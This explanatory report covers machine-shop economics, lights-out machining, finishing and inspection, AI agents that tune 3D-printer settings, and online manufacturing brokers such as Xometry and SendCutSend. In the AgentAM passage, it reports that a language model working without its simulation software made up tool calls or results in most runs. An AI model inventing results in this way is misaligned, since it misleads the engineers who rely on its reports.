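Modern Machine Shop has surveyed American machine shops since 2011. Each participant now gets a customised report, and the samples on the publisher's website are easy to misread, because the most prominent numbers belong to a single shop. An older edition, Modern Machine Shop's *Top Shops Executive Summary* (2015), contains medians for whole groups. It covers 277 participants and their work in 2014. The last row of this table multiplies the hours by the spindle utilisation (the share of a machine's running time during which it is cutting) and divides by 24:

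| Median, 2015 edition | Top Shops | Other shops | All shops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup time | 90 min | 67.5 min | 70 min |
| Hours in production per day | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Spindle utilisation | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| Share of 24 hours spent cutting | 34% | 27% | 29% |

So the typical machine was cutting for about seven hours a day. This is approximate, because multiplying two medians doesn't give the median of the product. The figure also varies between samples. Modern Machine Shop's *Top Shops Executive Summary* (2013) has medians of 12 hours and 70 per cent, which gives 8.4 hours, or 35 per cent of the day.

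The best shops took longest over their setups, even though they were more likely to own equipment for speeding them up. In 2015, 56 per cent of them used quick-change workholding, against 38 per cent of the others. The magazine suggests that the best shops were making more complex parts with higher profit margins. If so, setup time depends on the difficulty of the work as well as on how well a shop is organised, so a shop's average is a poor guide to how long an unfamiliar part would take.

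The customised reports give some idea of more recent setup times. In the 2025 sample, a setup time of 30 minutes puts a shop in the 81st percentile, where a higher percentile means a shorter setup. In an earlier sample (Gardner Business Media, 2023), a setup time of 240 minutes puts a shop in the 19th. If the two samples are comparable, about three-fifths of shops take between half an hour and four hours. The equivalent range in 2015 was half an hour to three hours. This evidence is limited, but it gives no sign that setup has become faster since 2015.

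These figures are all estimates by the people who run the shops. MachineMetrics, which sells monitoring systems, instead collects data directly from the controls and sensors of thousands of machines. Its *State of the Industry Report* gives an average utilisation of 25.9 per cent for American machines in 2022. Most companies were at around 17 to 20 per cent, while a few reached the sixties. The busiest hour was 10 a.m. and the quietest was 4 a.m. The company describes its sample as representative, but its customers have chosen to pay for monitoring and may not be typical.

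The survey and sensor figures are closer than they first appear if the surveyed shops were describing working days and closed at weekends. Their 29 per cent of a day would then be about 21 per cent of a week, close to the level of most MachineMetrics customers.

Richard Hefner, who works for another monitoring company, told Modern Machine Shop that owners like to assume their shops run at 70 per cent or better, but that the data usually show something in the mid-30s or even the mid-20s. Some of those owners are probably too optimistic, but others may be counting only the hours when the shop is open, in which case 70 per cent could be about right.

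### Robots that load machines

A shop can reduce labour within a batch by having a robot load the machine. *Best Practices of Top U.S. Shops* reports that the share of Top Shops with such robots rose from 11 per cent in 2011 to nearly a quarter in 2015.

The robot loads a block into the machine, waits for the cutting to finish, and takes the part out. *Evaluating Robot Program Performance with Power Consumption Driven Metrics* (2025) notes that the robot typically uses cameras and sensors to find each block. In the paper's experiment, however, the block was always in the same place, and there was no machine. The robot stood still for a while to represent the cutting. This was enough to study power consumption, but it left out the hardest parts of the job, such as seating a block firmly in a vice that has chips in it.

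A loading robot can also make setup longer, because someone may have to change its gripper and show it where to find the new blocks. If this adds R minutes to the setup and the robot saves m minutes of a person's time on each part, it saves labour overall only when:

n > R / m

If a robot adds 30 minutes of setup and saves one minute per part, it saves time overall only in batches of more than 30 parts. For a single bracket, it would add 29 minutes. Better vision and grippers that fit many shapes would shorten the extra setup, making robots more useful to shops with varied work.

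Some shops with varied work already use robots to handle parts. Modern Machine Shop's *Inside the Top Shops Program* (2025) profiles Midway Swiss Turn in Ohio, where two machinists usually look after nine CNC machines. The company has invested in five-axis machining with robotic part handling. Several of its machines are Swiss-type lathes, which commonly run from bar stock, so the robot probably accounts for only part of that ratio.

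A machine shop may change jobs several times a day, and each change can involve a new gripper and a new fixture for the robot as well as new code. The Economist reports that a manufacturer can now reprogram a robot for another job "with a tweak to their code". Its example is Foxconn, which moved robots from fitting iPhone home buttons to installing microchips, but both of those jobs are long production runs.

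Fixtures are harder to automate than loading. *Shell-Type Soft Jig for Holding Objects during Disassembly* (2025) reviews several attempts. Researchers have written software that designs fixtures from standard blocks and clamps, and built fixtures that rearrange themselves, including one that controls multiple clamps with only three actuators. Rigid designs like these hold a part precisely but fit a limited range of shapes. A "jamming" jig fits many more shapes. Its flexible membrane moulds itself around the object and holds it when a pump draws out the air, but the membrane isn't stiff enough to align the object well or keep it steady.

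The paper is about taking products apart. Milling would demand more of a jig, because the cutter pushes hard on the part and a movement of a few hundredths of a millimetre can matter. A soft jig that works poorly for disassembly is unlikely to hold a block of metal steadily enough for milling.

Shops can automate fixture changes by having people prepare many fixtures in advance for the machine to swap. Aerotech Machining in Georgia, another shop in Modern Machine Shop's 2025 profiles, has two operators running a cell of three machines that share 44 pallets and hold 400 tools in total. Many jobs need no new cutters because so many tools are already loaded and measured, and a job that comes back every month can keep its fixture on a pallet. The company also bought a new manual lathe for a 22-foot shaft because the job came up too rarely to justify a CNC machine.

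### Running with nobody there

Lights-out operation means running machines for hours with nobody present. Zelinski, in *How to Succeed at Lights-Out Machining*, calls it more important than people in metalworking appreciate. The most basic requirement is enough work within the machine's reach. If a cell has P pallets with k parts on each, a cycle time of c minutes and M machines, it can run for at most:

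T = P k c / M

A cell the size of Aerotech's, with three machines and 44 full pallets, would run out of work in less than two and a half hours if each pallet held one part and each part took ten minutes to machine. With twelve parts per pallet, it would run for about 29 hours. Shops often fit several parts on each pallet by clamping them around the sides of an upright block called a tombstone, which someone still has to load during the day.

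Cutters also wear out. Suppose a cutter lasts for an hour of cutting and spends three minutes on each bracket. Making 84 brackets in a 14-hour overnight run takes just over four hours of cutting with that tool, so the machine should start the night with five copies. The controller tracks each copy's cutting time and switches to the next when one is due for replacement.

A tool can also break early. If a drill snaps and the machine carries on, the tap that follows will probably snap too. The machine can touch each tool against a sensor after use to check that it is still the right length. If it isn't, the machine can put that pallet aside and go on to the next one. A probe can also check that a block is present and in the right position before cutting starts.

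Chips are another common problem. Long strands of metal wrap around the cutter, and piles of chips can bury the part or stop it from sitting flat. High-pressure coolant breaks up the strands and washes them away. In 2015, 81 per cent of Top Shops had machines that deliver coolant through the tool, compared with 49 per cent of other shops. The machine can also run out of blocks overnight and sit idle until morning.

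These precautions work best on a part the shop has already made. A person is most likely to need to intervene during the first run of a new program, so it makes sense to test new jobs during the day and run familiar ones at night. An AI system that made an unfamiliar part every night would lose much of the benefit.

Fanuc, the best-known success, fits this pattern. The Japanese maker of robots and CNC controllers has run lights-out production since 2001. In the early years, its robots built about 50 other robots a day and could work unsupervised for up to 30 days. Few machine shops have any of Fanuc's advantages: it designs the products, the robots that build them and many of the controls, and it builds similar machines repeatedly.

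*Job Shops by the Numbers* (2022), from AMT, an American trade association for manufacturing technology, reports that 58 per cent of leading shops do some lights-out or unattended machining. That could mean anything from an hour after everyone has gone home to a whole weekend. The low utilisation that MachineMetrics recorded at 4 in the morning suggests that most machines still stop for the night.

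### General Motors at Saginaw

General Motors had 302 robots in 1980 and planned to have 14,000 by the end of the decade, according to Assembly Magazine. One of its projects was a "factory of the future" in Saginaw, Michigan. The Economist reports that it was planned as a lights-out factory, but costs went far over budget, the robots couldn't tell car models apart or fit bumpers, and the plant closed.

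Parts of that story seem to belong to another factory. *'Learning laboratory' aims to perfect automation concepts* (Kochan, 1988) describes the Saginaw plant, called Vanguard, as a $52 million investment in making axles for front-wheel-drive cars, so it would have had no bumpers to fit. It was also small, with 42 workers over two shifts, and GM intended it as a testing ground, according to the University of Texas' *GM's Plants*. The detail about bumpers probably comes from one of GM's big assembly plants, most likely Detroit-Hamtramck, which opened in 1985 with 260 robots and was still working at half capacity a year later. The University of Texas account attributes this to adjusting the robots too late.

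Kochan reports that the machining area at Saginaw was fully operational by April 1988. The assembly area had barely reached the commissioning stage, and GM hadn't yet built the automated system for gathering the parts that each assembly needed. GM had much more trouble automating the work of collecting and assembling parts than it had with machining, although the machine tools had the advantage of making only axles.

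More robots might not have helped GM much anyway. The University of Texas's *Failure Reasons* compares GM's automated plants with NUMMI, a joint venture in California where Toyota's managers took over an old GM factory. The managers left out most of the new technology, organised the workers into teams and gave them more power to stop the line when they saw a problem. NUMMI became as productive as GM's high-tech factories.

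## Finishing and inspecting parts

Parts made during an unattended overnight run usually aren't ready to use. A milled part may need only a few minutes of light work, but a metal print needs a series of further operations, some on equipment that few machine shops own. Someone also has to check whether the parts are good enough to use.

### Finishing a machined part

A worker can quickly scrape the burrs off a single milled bracket by hand, but shops often tumble large batches in a vibrating tub of abrasive stones. The stones round off every exposed edge, including any that should stay sharp. The worst burrs are those that form where two drilled holes meet inside a part, because they are hard to reach and one that breaks loose inside a valve can jam it.

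The bracket also needs cleaning. Coolant and chips collect in its threaded holes, and an oily film stops coatings from sticking. An industrial washer can clean the bracket once somebody has loaded it.

Aluminium bar usually arrives from the supplier already hardened, so the bracket doesn't need heat treatment, but a steel gear often does. The shop typically cuts the gear while the steel is soft, hardens it in a furnace, and then grinds it to size because the heat has distorted it. Grinding requires another machine and another setup.

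Coating a part can change its dimensions. Hard anodising, a common treatment for aluminium, turns the surface into a tough oxide layer that grows about half inwards and half outwards. A layer 0.05 mm thick therefore shrinks a 10 mm hole to about 9.95 mm. Threads tighten by about twice as much because their sides slope. Either the designer allows for this or someone plugs the holes before anodising. Many shops send parts to specialists for coating and heat treatment, so a bracket that took ten minutes to cut may be away for days.

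### Finishing a metal print

A metal print is essentially welded to its build plate, as Modern Machine Shop's *After the Build Is Done Why Do the Bills Keep Coming?* puts it. The prices in this table are the magazine's rough figures:

| Step | Who or what usually does it | Rough price |
|---|---|---|
| Remove loose powder | A person, or a machine that shakes and turns the plate | Mostly labour |
| Relieve stress | A furnace that can hold the whole plate | $500–600 a batch |
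| Cut the parts from the plate | A wire cutter or a bandsaw | $200–300 a plate by wire |
| Remove supports | A person with hand tools, or a mill | Depends on the part |
| Close internal pores | A hot isostatic press | $500–2,000 |
| Machine threads and mating faces | A machine tool that a person has set up | Depends on the part |
| Finish the surface | A person, a blasting cabinet or a chemical bath | Hundreds of dollars or more |

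A part removed from the build plate before stress relief may warp or crack, so the furnace has to be big enough to hold the plate as well as the part. Modern Machine Shop puts the price of a suitable oven at $10,000 to $30,000 and a vacuum furnace at about $100,000.

A wire cutter erodes a thin slot under the parts with sparks from an electrified wire, which can take a few hours. A bandsaw takes minutes and leaves a rougher cut, but the bottoms of the parts need machining anyway. Some nickel alloys are difficult to saw because they harden as the blade cuts them.

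Removing supports is harder to automate because each part has them in different places. A mill can cut them off only if its tools can reach them with the clamps in the way, according to *Optimizing Build Orientation for Support Removal using Multi-Axis Machining* (2021). This is similar to MillBill's reach test for the bracket, except that the build angle partly determines where the supports are. *Automatic Support Removal for Additive Manufacturing Post Processing* (2019) lists choosing the angle that needs the least support as one of the most popular strategies. But a bent pipe might need very little support at one angle and still have that support inside the bend, where nobody can get it out. The method in the 2021 paper therefore looks for an angle that keeps the supports small and within reach of a cutter.

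Hot isostatic pressing squeezes a heated part with gas at a pressure of at least 100 megapascals, about a thousand times atmospheric pressure. It can't close pores that are open to the surface, because the gas flows into them. Modern Machine Shop reports that parts treated this way often need no separate heat treatment.

Machining comes late because heat treatment may change the part's size. Few prints meet their specifications as built. Finding a zero point on a print can be awkward, however. The sawn block for the bracket had flat sides to push against a stop, but a curved, lightweight print may have no flat face at all. In that case, someone has to design a fixture, or the designer has to add temporary pads for the clamps to grip.

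The furnace, the press and the wire cutter can run unattended once loaded. People still do most of the work between these steps, such as moving parts, clamping them and deciding whether they are ready for the next one.

### What finishing costs

The cost model by Barclift and colleagues, a conference paper, covers two real parts from the same laser printer. One is a titanium upright (the part of a car's suspension that carries the wheel) and the other is a piece of steel testing equipment. Each was alone on its plate. The operator costs $110 an hour, the printer and its gas cost $70, and the finishing bench costs $50. Removing the supports took three hours for the upright and two for the steel part. Multiplying out these rates and hours, with powder at its full price, gives:

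| Share of the total cost | Titanium upright | Steel part |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the file and the printer | 13% | 20% |
| Printing | 43% | 47% |
| Powder | 28% | 5% |
| Emptying and cleaning the printer | 5% | 10% |
| Stress relief and wire cutting | 6% | 11% |
| Removing supports | 5% | 7% |
| Total | $9,430 | $4,880 |

Everything after printing accounts for 16 per cent of the cost of the upright and 28 per cent of the cost of the steel part. Barclift and colleagues argue that the cost of a build should also include the value that the unmelted powder loses, which would make these shares smaller when the powder is new. In their most expensive case, this raises the cost of the upright to $16,500.

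The model also excludes any work after support removal. If the steel part needed hot isostatic pressing at the prices Modern Machine Shop gives, the work after printing would rise from 28 per cent of the cost to between 35 and 49 per cent, not counting any machining or inspection. Several parts printed on one plate could share much of that expense.

This helps to explain why published figures for post-processing's share of cost disagree. *Automatic Support Removal for Additive Manufacturing Post Processing* cites an average of about 8 per cent for metal printing, with 63 per cent for running the machine and 18 per cent for material. Laser Focus World's *Wohlers Associates publishes report on post-processing in additive manufacturing* gives a consultancy's figure of nearly 27 per cent for printed parts in general. The table could support a figure close to either, depending on whether post-processing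 means removing the supports or everything after the laser stops. A peer-reviewed model, *Activity-based costing of laser powder-bed additive manufacturing incorporating discrete event simulation* (2025), simulates the full chain of steps because earlier models lacked detail outside the build. It finds that post-processing significantly affects total cost, and that the part's shape and the production rate also matter.

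Labour may be a tighter limit than money. *Informing Additive Manufacturing technology adoption* (2017) uses a company's figure of 37 minutes per metal part for removing supports, improving the surface, washing and inspecting. At that rate, one person can finish about 13 parts in an eight-hour day, however many printers the company owns. Larger batches don't help much, because this work, unlike setup, has to be repeated for every part.

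### Measuring the part

Different instruments find different faults:

| Method | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed gauge | Whether one feature, such as a thread, is within its limits | How far out it is, and every other feature |
| Coordinate measuring machine | The size and position of holes and faces, often to a few thousandths of a millimetre | Faults between the points it touches, and internal flaws |
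| Optical scanner | Warping and other errors across the visible surface | Deep holes, internal flaws and very small errors |
| X-ray tomography | Pores, cracks, blocked channels and internal dimensions | Flaws below its resolution, and much of the detail in thick, dense metal |

A coordinate measuring machine moves a small ball-tipped probe until it touches the part, and records the position. To check the bracket's hole spacing, it might touch the wall of each hole at eight points, fit a circle to each set, and calculate the distance between the centres. A probe on the mill can do the same, but it moves on the same axes the mill used to cut the part. If the mill travels 50.1 mm whenever its controller reads 50 mm, it will drill the holes too far apart and then measure their spacing as correct.

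Drawings normally give sizes at 20°C. An aluminium bracket 80 mm long is about 0.018 mm longer at 30°C, so a precision shop lets parts cool before measuring them.

X-ray tomography takes hundreds or thousands of images as the part turns, and a computer combines them into a three-dimensional map made of small cubes. If the detector has 2,000 pixels across an 80 mm part, each cube is 0.04 mm wide. A pore needs to span about three cubes to stand out, so the scan would reliably show only pores wider than about 0.12 mm. A larger part has to sit further from the X-ray source to fit in the image, which makes the cubes bigger. Modern Machine Shop estimates that a scanner will easily cost $1 million to buy, install and operate. Cheaper tests include a dye that seeps into surface cracks, and ultrasound, which reflects off flaws inside the metal.

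A quality engineer usually plans the measurement, choosing which features matter, which faces to measure from and how many points to take. Software can write much of the measuring program if the CAD model includes the tolerances, but often they appear only on the drawing. After the part is measured, the computer compares each result with its tolerance limits.

Inspectors need a rule for borderline results. If the drawing allows a hole spacing of 49.9 to 50.1 mm and the measurement could be wrong by 0.01 mm, a cautious inspector accepts only readings between 49.91 and 50.09 mm. When a part is outside the limits, someone has to decide whether to repair it, scrap it or use it anyway. Using it can be sensible, but only someone who knows what the part does can judge that.

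### How defects add up

Inspection matters more as products get more complicated. If each part is good with probability p, and defects are independent, then the chance that all n parts of an assembly are good is pⁿ. For 50 parts without inspection:

- At p = 0.98, all 50 parts are good 36 per cent of the time.
- At p = 0.95, the figure is 8 per cent.

To get 90 per cent of assemblies right without inspection, a shop could afford only about one bad part in 475.

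Inspection doesn't have to be perfect to change this. Suppose it passes every good part and catches a share d of the bad ones. The probability that an accepted part is good is then:

q = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

If 95 per cent of parts are made correctly and inspection catches 90 per cent of the defective ones, about 99.5 per cent of the parts that pass are good. The chance that all 50 parts in an assembly are good is then 77 per cent, compared with 8 per cent without inspection. The shop has to make only two or three extra parts per assembly to replace the rejects. If 98 per cent of parts are made correctly, inspection raises the chance from 36 to 90 per cent.

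Defects are rarely independent. If an operator enters the wrong tool length, a whole batch may be bad, and checking the first part would catch the error. But a drill can snap or a pore can form at any time, so checking the first part reveals little about the fiftieth. An AI system ordering or making a machine with many different parts would find inspection harder, since nearly every part would be the first of its kind.

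### Qualifying a process

Aircraft components and implants need more than measurement of the finished part, because some properties, such as how many load cycles the part can survive, can be known for certain only by breaking it. Manufacturers therefore qualify the process by fixing the material, machine, settings and heat treatment, breaking test pieces made that way, and then making the real parts the same way. During production they may also print "witness" bars next to the real parts and pull the bars apart.

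This takes a lot of testing. If N test parts all pass, a manufacturer can be 95 per cent confident that at least a share r of all parts are good when:

rᴺ ≤ 0.05

If 149 copies of a part all pass a destructive test, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that at least 98% of such parts would pass. Few customers who need only one part would have 149 copies destroyed, so for small orders, manufacturers rely on evidence from similar parts and on wide safety margins. They can reuse some of the existing evidence for a new shape if the material and settings stay the same. But thin walls cool differently from thick ones, so the new shape may still need its own tests.

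The powder needs checking too, even when it is new. Barclift and colleagues cite a study by Axelsson that examined titanium powder from three manufacturers and found nitrogen, chlorine and yttrium outside the limits of the relevant standard. For reused powder, the standards leave the decision to the supplier and the customer.

Measuring only total porosity can miss a problem. In another study that Barclift and colleagues review, Seyda and co-workers reused titanium powder over 12 builds. Total porosity fell from 0.11 to 0.05 per cent, but the individual pores grew. Seyda's group identified those pores as the cause of stress concentrations, where cracks tend to start.

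### Monitoring a print as it grows

Each internal layer of a print is briefly exposed before the next one covers it, so sensors can be used to check for flaws that would later require X-rays to find. A camera can show an uneven layer of powder or an edge that has curled up, and a thermal camera can show where the metal or plastic is too hot or too cold.

Software can also act on what the sensors find. Pak, Alvarado and Barati Farimani (2026), in *AI Agentic Selective Laser Sintering Process Optimization*, describe an earlier system by Jadhav and co-workers for plastic extrusion. An AI agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o checked a photograph of each layer for faults such as stringing and corrected the settings for later layers. In the best compression test result, a part printed with the agent had five times the peak load of the same part printed without it. That ratio also depends heavily on how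 bad the uncorrected print was.

Sensor resolution limits what such a system can detect. Pak and colleagues' powder-bed printer has a thermal camera with 32 by 24 pixels. If the picture covers only the printer's 150 mm square bed, each pixel averages the temperature over roughly 5 by 6 mm. The laser spot is about 0.3 mm across, so the camera can show that one side of the bed is too cool, but not that the laser missed a spot.

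A part that triggers a sensor warning during printing may still be good. The next pass of the laser might melt the flaw away, or hot isostatic pressing might close a pore. Before monitoring can replace X-ray scans, someone has to scan or cut open enough parts to learn which warnings matter and how many flaws the sensors miss.

### AI agents that choose the printer's settings

Pak and colleagues used an AI agent to tune a printer between builds and tested the results on real prints. They printed in plastic, on a printer they had assembled from a kit. The agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Fable model, could read material data sheets, look up earlier builds and test results, and create new print settings. It could also print a grid of 25 small patches, each with different settings, to find a starting point. A person could review its proposed settings and reasoning before each build.

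People then did the physical work. The powder cooled overnight, often for more than eight hours, before somebody dug out the test bars, sieved the powder and pulled or bent the bars in a testing machine. These are the results for a nylon called PA11 Onyx:

| Batch | Change in main settings | Stiffness (MPa) | Strength (MPa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | Starting point | 934 | 15.7 |
| P | Less laser energy and less overlap | 827 | 16.6 |
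| Q | Original overlap restored | 1,323 | 22.1 |
| R | Slightly more energy, bed 2°C hotter | 1,571 | 36.3 |
| Manufacturer's data sheet | | 1,680 | 55 |

After four batches, stiffness reached 94 per cent of the data-sheet value, but strength reached only 66 per cent. The powder works best in a nitrogen-filled printer, which may explain part of the gap. The agent did better with a blend of two other nylons, one of them glass-filled. The blend's strength rose from 14.4 to 44.4 megapascals in three batches, compared with data-sheet values of 38 for the glass-filled nylon and 47 for the other.

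These figures overstate the quality of a typical part, because each comes from the best specimen in its batch. Bars from one side of the bed were consistently stiffer than bars from the other, and one weak bar in batch Q broke before its test began. A customer's part would have to be good wherever it was printed on the bed. The agent improved the settings, but the experiment doesn't show that it was better than a person. The researchers had already tuned the printer by hand over about 15 batches of the glass-filled nylon on its own, and the agent could use those records. Neither a person nor a conventional optimiser tuned PA11 Onyx or the blend for comparison.

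For metal, Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani (2026), in *AgentAM*, tested an agent only against simulations. It recommends a laser power and speed for stainless steel. Formulas fitted to 279 simulated laser tracks predict the size of the melt pool, the small puddle of metal under the laser, and three rules then predict the result:

- If the pool's depth is more than 1.25 times its width, the laser has bored a narrow cavity, which can trap gas as a pore.
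- Otherwise, if the pool is less than 137 micrometres deep, the thickness of the powder layer, the new metal won't bond properly to the metal below.
- Otherwise, if its length is between 2.35 and 3.7 times its width, the pool is likely to break up into beads.

At 300 watts and 800 mm a second, for example, the predicted pool is 143 micrometres deep, 179 wide and 493 long. It is deep enough, but its length is 2.76 times its width, so the software predicts beads. At 320 watts and 630 mm a second, the pool passes all three tests.

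The language model, Claude Opus 4.5, only translates an engineer's request into calls to this software and reports the answer. It did this well in 725 trial runs. It passed on the intended power and speed in 98.5 per cent of the runs that tested this skill, and it met every stated limit in all 65 runs that asked for the best settings under achievable limits. Without the software, the same model made up tool calls or results in 80 per cent of runs, so a shop could not rely on its unaided answers.

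The agent also chose fragile settings when given a poor goal. Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani asked it for the least spatter, the droplets that fly out of the melt pool and cause flaws where they land. In 12 of 17 requests, the settings that best met this goal produced a pool within 10 micrometres of being too shallow, so a small drift in the laser could ruin the part. Requiring a safety margin moved the settings away from that limit but increased spatter by up to 40 per cent. With a 2 per cent variation in power and speed and realistic prediction errors, the margin raised the median chance of staying within the rules from 72 to 91 per cent.

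Those percentages still depend on the rules being right. When Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani changed the limit on depth from 1.0 to 1.5 times the width, both within the range other researchers have reported, the share of all settings counted as safe grew from 6 to 29 per cent. They conclude that the limit needs to be calibrated with physical builds before anyone uses the recommended settings in production.

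## On-demand manufacturing networks

An on-demand manufacturing network prices uploaded designs and has them made, either in its own factories or by outside suppliers, so customers don't need their own machines. An AI system could use such a network to get parts without controlling any machine. It would mainly need a design, money and a delivery address.

### From upload to delivery

Xometry is an American broker that passes its customers' orders to outside machine shops. Its guide for new customers explains the process step by step.

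To order the L-shaped bracket, the buyer creates an account and uploads the CAD model. Software analyses the geometry and suggests a process and a material. The version Xometry launched in the second quarter of 2026 chooses among 20 processes (Xometry, 2026). Customers accept its suggestions more than 85 per cent of the time, according to MarketBeat's *Xometry Q2 Earnings Call Highlights*. Some may just leave the suggested options unchanged, so the suggestions may be right less often than that.

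The buyer can then change the material and finish, and chooses the quantity and type of inspection report. Xometry also has an option for tapped holes, which the buyer needs to select if the bracket's CAD model shows the threaded holes as plain cylinders. A buyer who overlooks it could receive a bracket that matches the order but has two smooth holes.

Before payment, the website shows the results of an automated design-for-manufacturing (DFM) check. Typical problems are walls too thin to cut without bending and inside corners too sharp for a round cutter. The check doesn't cover whether the part will work as intended. A bracket with holes 55 mm apart will pass even if the machine it bolts to needs them 50 mm apart.

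The buyer also chooses economy, standard or expedited delivery. In the first quarter of 2026, Xometry (2026) introduced software that predicts how long machined parts will take, and began offering some business customers lead times as short as one day. Companies that pass a credit check can pay later.

The process can be fully automatic up to this point. After checkout, Xometry's experts confirm that a shop can make the part, and the company then matches the order to a supplier. Fictiv, another broker, has manufacturing engineers on site who confirm each match.

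Xometry's software also sets the price it offers a shop for the job, based partly on the shop's machines, the quality of its past work and how often it ships on time. Shops receive these offers in an app that Xometry (2025) launched the previous autumn, and use it to send back photos, certificates, signatures and progress updates.

The shop that accepts the bracket order then does all the programming, setup, cutting, finishing and inspection. Xometry's interface for its suppliers' software reports this work as a few status messages, such as "Production Started" and "Inspection Started".

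The shop that makes a part often measures it too, so the buyer depends on the shop's honesty and on the broker noticing when a supplier's parts keep failing. The buyer of an important part can pay for a formal inspection report or measure the part again on arrival.

International orders have to clear customs. Fictiv acts as the importer of record, which makes it legally responsible for the customs paperwork and tariffs, so the buyer doesn't have to deal with either.

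If the buyer wants more brackets later, Xometry tries to send the job to the same shop. That shop already has a working program and has dealt with any problems on the first part.

### The labour in an instant price

When a broker shows a price within seconds, no shop has yet agreed to do the work. The broker predicts what a shop will accept and adds its own share. If the broker quotes $100 and the cheapest suitable shop wants $110, the broker loses money on the order.

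This is why Xometry puts so much effort into predicting costs. Its newest software bases its predictions on the part's geometry, material and finish, and on whether it is the only part in the job. MarketBeat reports that the software improved the accuracy of CNC cost predictions by about 15 per cent. It is hard to say how far off a typical quote is now without knowing how large the errors were before.

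A simple formula shows what the buyer pays for. Suppose a shop charges r dollars an hour, setup takes S hours, the cycle time is c hours and the metal for each part costs m dollars. If the buyer orders n parts and the broker keeps a share g of the price, each part costs:

P = (r (S / n + c) + m) / (1 − g)

Take a shop that charges $100 an hour, with the same one-hour setup and ten-minute cycle as before, and $3 of aluminium in each bracket. The broker keeps 35 per cent, close to Xometry's actual margin of 34.7 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. The price then breaks down as follows:

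| Brackets ordered | Setup | Cutting and metal | Broker's share | Price of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $20 | $64 | $184 |
| 10 | $10 | $20 | $16 | $46 |
| 100 | $1 | $20 | $11 | $32 |

Setup accounts for more than half the price of a single bracket. That price excludes finishing and inspection. Spending 15 minutes deburring and measuring each bracket would add $38 per bracket, whether the buyer ordered one or a hundred.

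Anyone who buys a part also pays people to set up the machine, finish the part and inspect it, although the website hides this labour.

Automation seems to let Xometry sell more parts with relatively few extra office staff, but the company still has to pay for the machining. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue was 41 per cent higher than a year earlier, while its operating expenses, which cover things like sales, software and office staff, rose by only 19 per cent on the company's preferred measure. MarketBeat's figures for the marketplace imply that the cost of having parts made, most of which goes to the shops, rose by about 47 per cent, slightly faster than the marketplace's sales.

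SendCutSend, which makes parts in its own factories, also needs many workers. *Autodesk Opens Fusion to AI Agents as SendCutSend Banks $110 Million*, an anonymous post on a technology blog, reports that the company has automated its quoting and order routing, so an order reaches the factory floor within seconds. Yet WVIA's *From single customer to Fortune500 companies, specialized manufacturer to open* (2026) reports that SendCutSend plans to create 309 jobs over three years at a new plant in Pennsylvania, where it is investing $63 million, or about $200,000 per job. Some of those jobs may be in offices, and the plan could change, but the company clearly expects the plant to need more than a handful of technicians.

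Hiring labour this way would be useful to an AI system because it wouldn't have to find and instruct a machinist or know how tightly to clamp a bracket. But it would still depend on people in the shop to make the parts, and they could ask questions or turn the job down.

### Brokers and factory owners

Xometry's revenue was $686.6 million in 2025. The company matched that in the first nine months of 2026, including $252 million in the third quarter. It made a profit of $1.9 million that quarter, its first under standard accounting rules, according to 3DPrint.com's *3D Printing Financials*.

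Xometry had more than 5,000 active suppliers in 50 countries in mid-2026, but it can't call on their full capacity. Its marketplace took in $215 million in the second quarter and spent about $140 million on fulfilling orders. Even if all $140 million went to suppliers, they would have received at most $28,000 each on average, perhaps enough to pay one or two workers for the quarter. Some suppliers probably received much more and many received less. A typical shop likely uses Xometry to fill spare hours.

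A broker can offer many processes and add capacity without buying machines. Xometry advertises more than 200 materials. But a new order may go to a shop that has never seen the part, and the broker has to keep quality consistent across thousands of businesses it doesn't run.

SendCutSend, by contrast, makes parts in its own factories in Nevada, Kentucky and Texas. It raised $110 million in May at a valuation of $1.01 billion (SendCutSend, 2026). Since 2018 it has made more than 30 million parts for over 300,000 customers, or about 100 per customer. It doesn't publish its revenue.

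SendCutSend mainly cuts flat parts from sheets of metal and other materials, which avoids much of the setup that makes a single milled bracket expensive. A laser doesn't push on the part, so nobody has to clamp each one separately. Nesting software can also fit parts from several orders onto one sheet, so the laser cuts them in one run. This makes it practical to sell a single part, and SendCutSend has no minimum order. Parts that need bending, threading or coating require more handling.

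SendCutSend says it can ship parts in as little as two days, while its founder, Jim Belosic, says they reach customers in one to three days. The two claims may refer to different services. According to the blog post, SendCutSend offers no general CNC machining, but the company lists it among its services, so the post is probably out of date on this point. Large and small customers use the same website, according to Autodesk's *SendCutSend Makes Manufacturing Easy and Accessible for Everyone*, and some order more than 10,000 units.

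Protolabs, another American company, combines the two approaches. Its revenue in 2025 was $533.1 million, of which $416.9 million came from its own factories and $116.2 million from outside suppliers. Supplier revenue grew by 15.7 per cent and factory revenue by 4.1 per cent. Protolabs also reported that its CNC machining revenue rose by 16.4 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, faster than its injection moulding or 3D printing revenue.

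China has its own large services. JLCPCB is best known for printed circuit boards, and its sister service JLC3DP sells 3D-printed parts, so a customer can order a device's electronics and casing from the same group. RapidDirect, a smaller company in Shenzhen, started in 2009, opened its online platform in 2019, and added instant quotes and automated DFM checks in 2021. For customers outside China, shipping and customs can offset some of the time saved by fast production.

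All of these companies are small compared with the industry they buy from or compete with. Xometry and Protolabs together took in about $1.2 billion in 2025, including injection moulding, 3D printing and other services. American machine shops alone take in tens of billions of dollars a year. Xometry calls the rest of the market "vast, fragmented" and "offline". Much of that work still begins with an email or a phone call to a shop the customer already knows, so an AI system that relied on instant-quote websites would not reach it.

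### What software agents can do today

The design half of the process is further along than the ordering half. In *Introducing the Fusion MCP*, Krenisky (2026) announced that AI tools could now act inside Fusion, Autodesk's widely used CAD and CAM program. Through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to other software, a language model can carry out a series of design changes in Fusion instead of telling a person which buttons to press.

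Autodesk offers three versions. One runs on the user's computer and acts on the design open in Fusion. Another runs remotely and handles administrative tasks, such as managing projects and inviting collaborators. The third, *Fusion Compute MCP Server Public Beta*, runs Fusion in the cloud, so an agent doesn't need a desktop computer with the program open. These tools don't guarantee good designs, and agents still struggle with complex mechanisms.

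Companies use similar language for very different ordering tools. SendCutSend publishes an ordering guide, a catalogue and engineering specifications as files for AI agents, and updates them daily. The catalogue covers 178 materials, 151 pieces of hardware and 25 finishes, with stock levels and size limits. An agent could use the files to choose an aluminium sheet that is in stock and to avoid a bend that the material can't take. SendCutSend doesn't advertise an interface for placing orders alongside the files.

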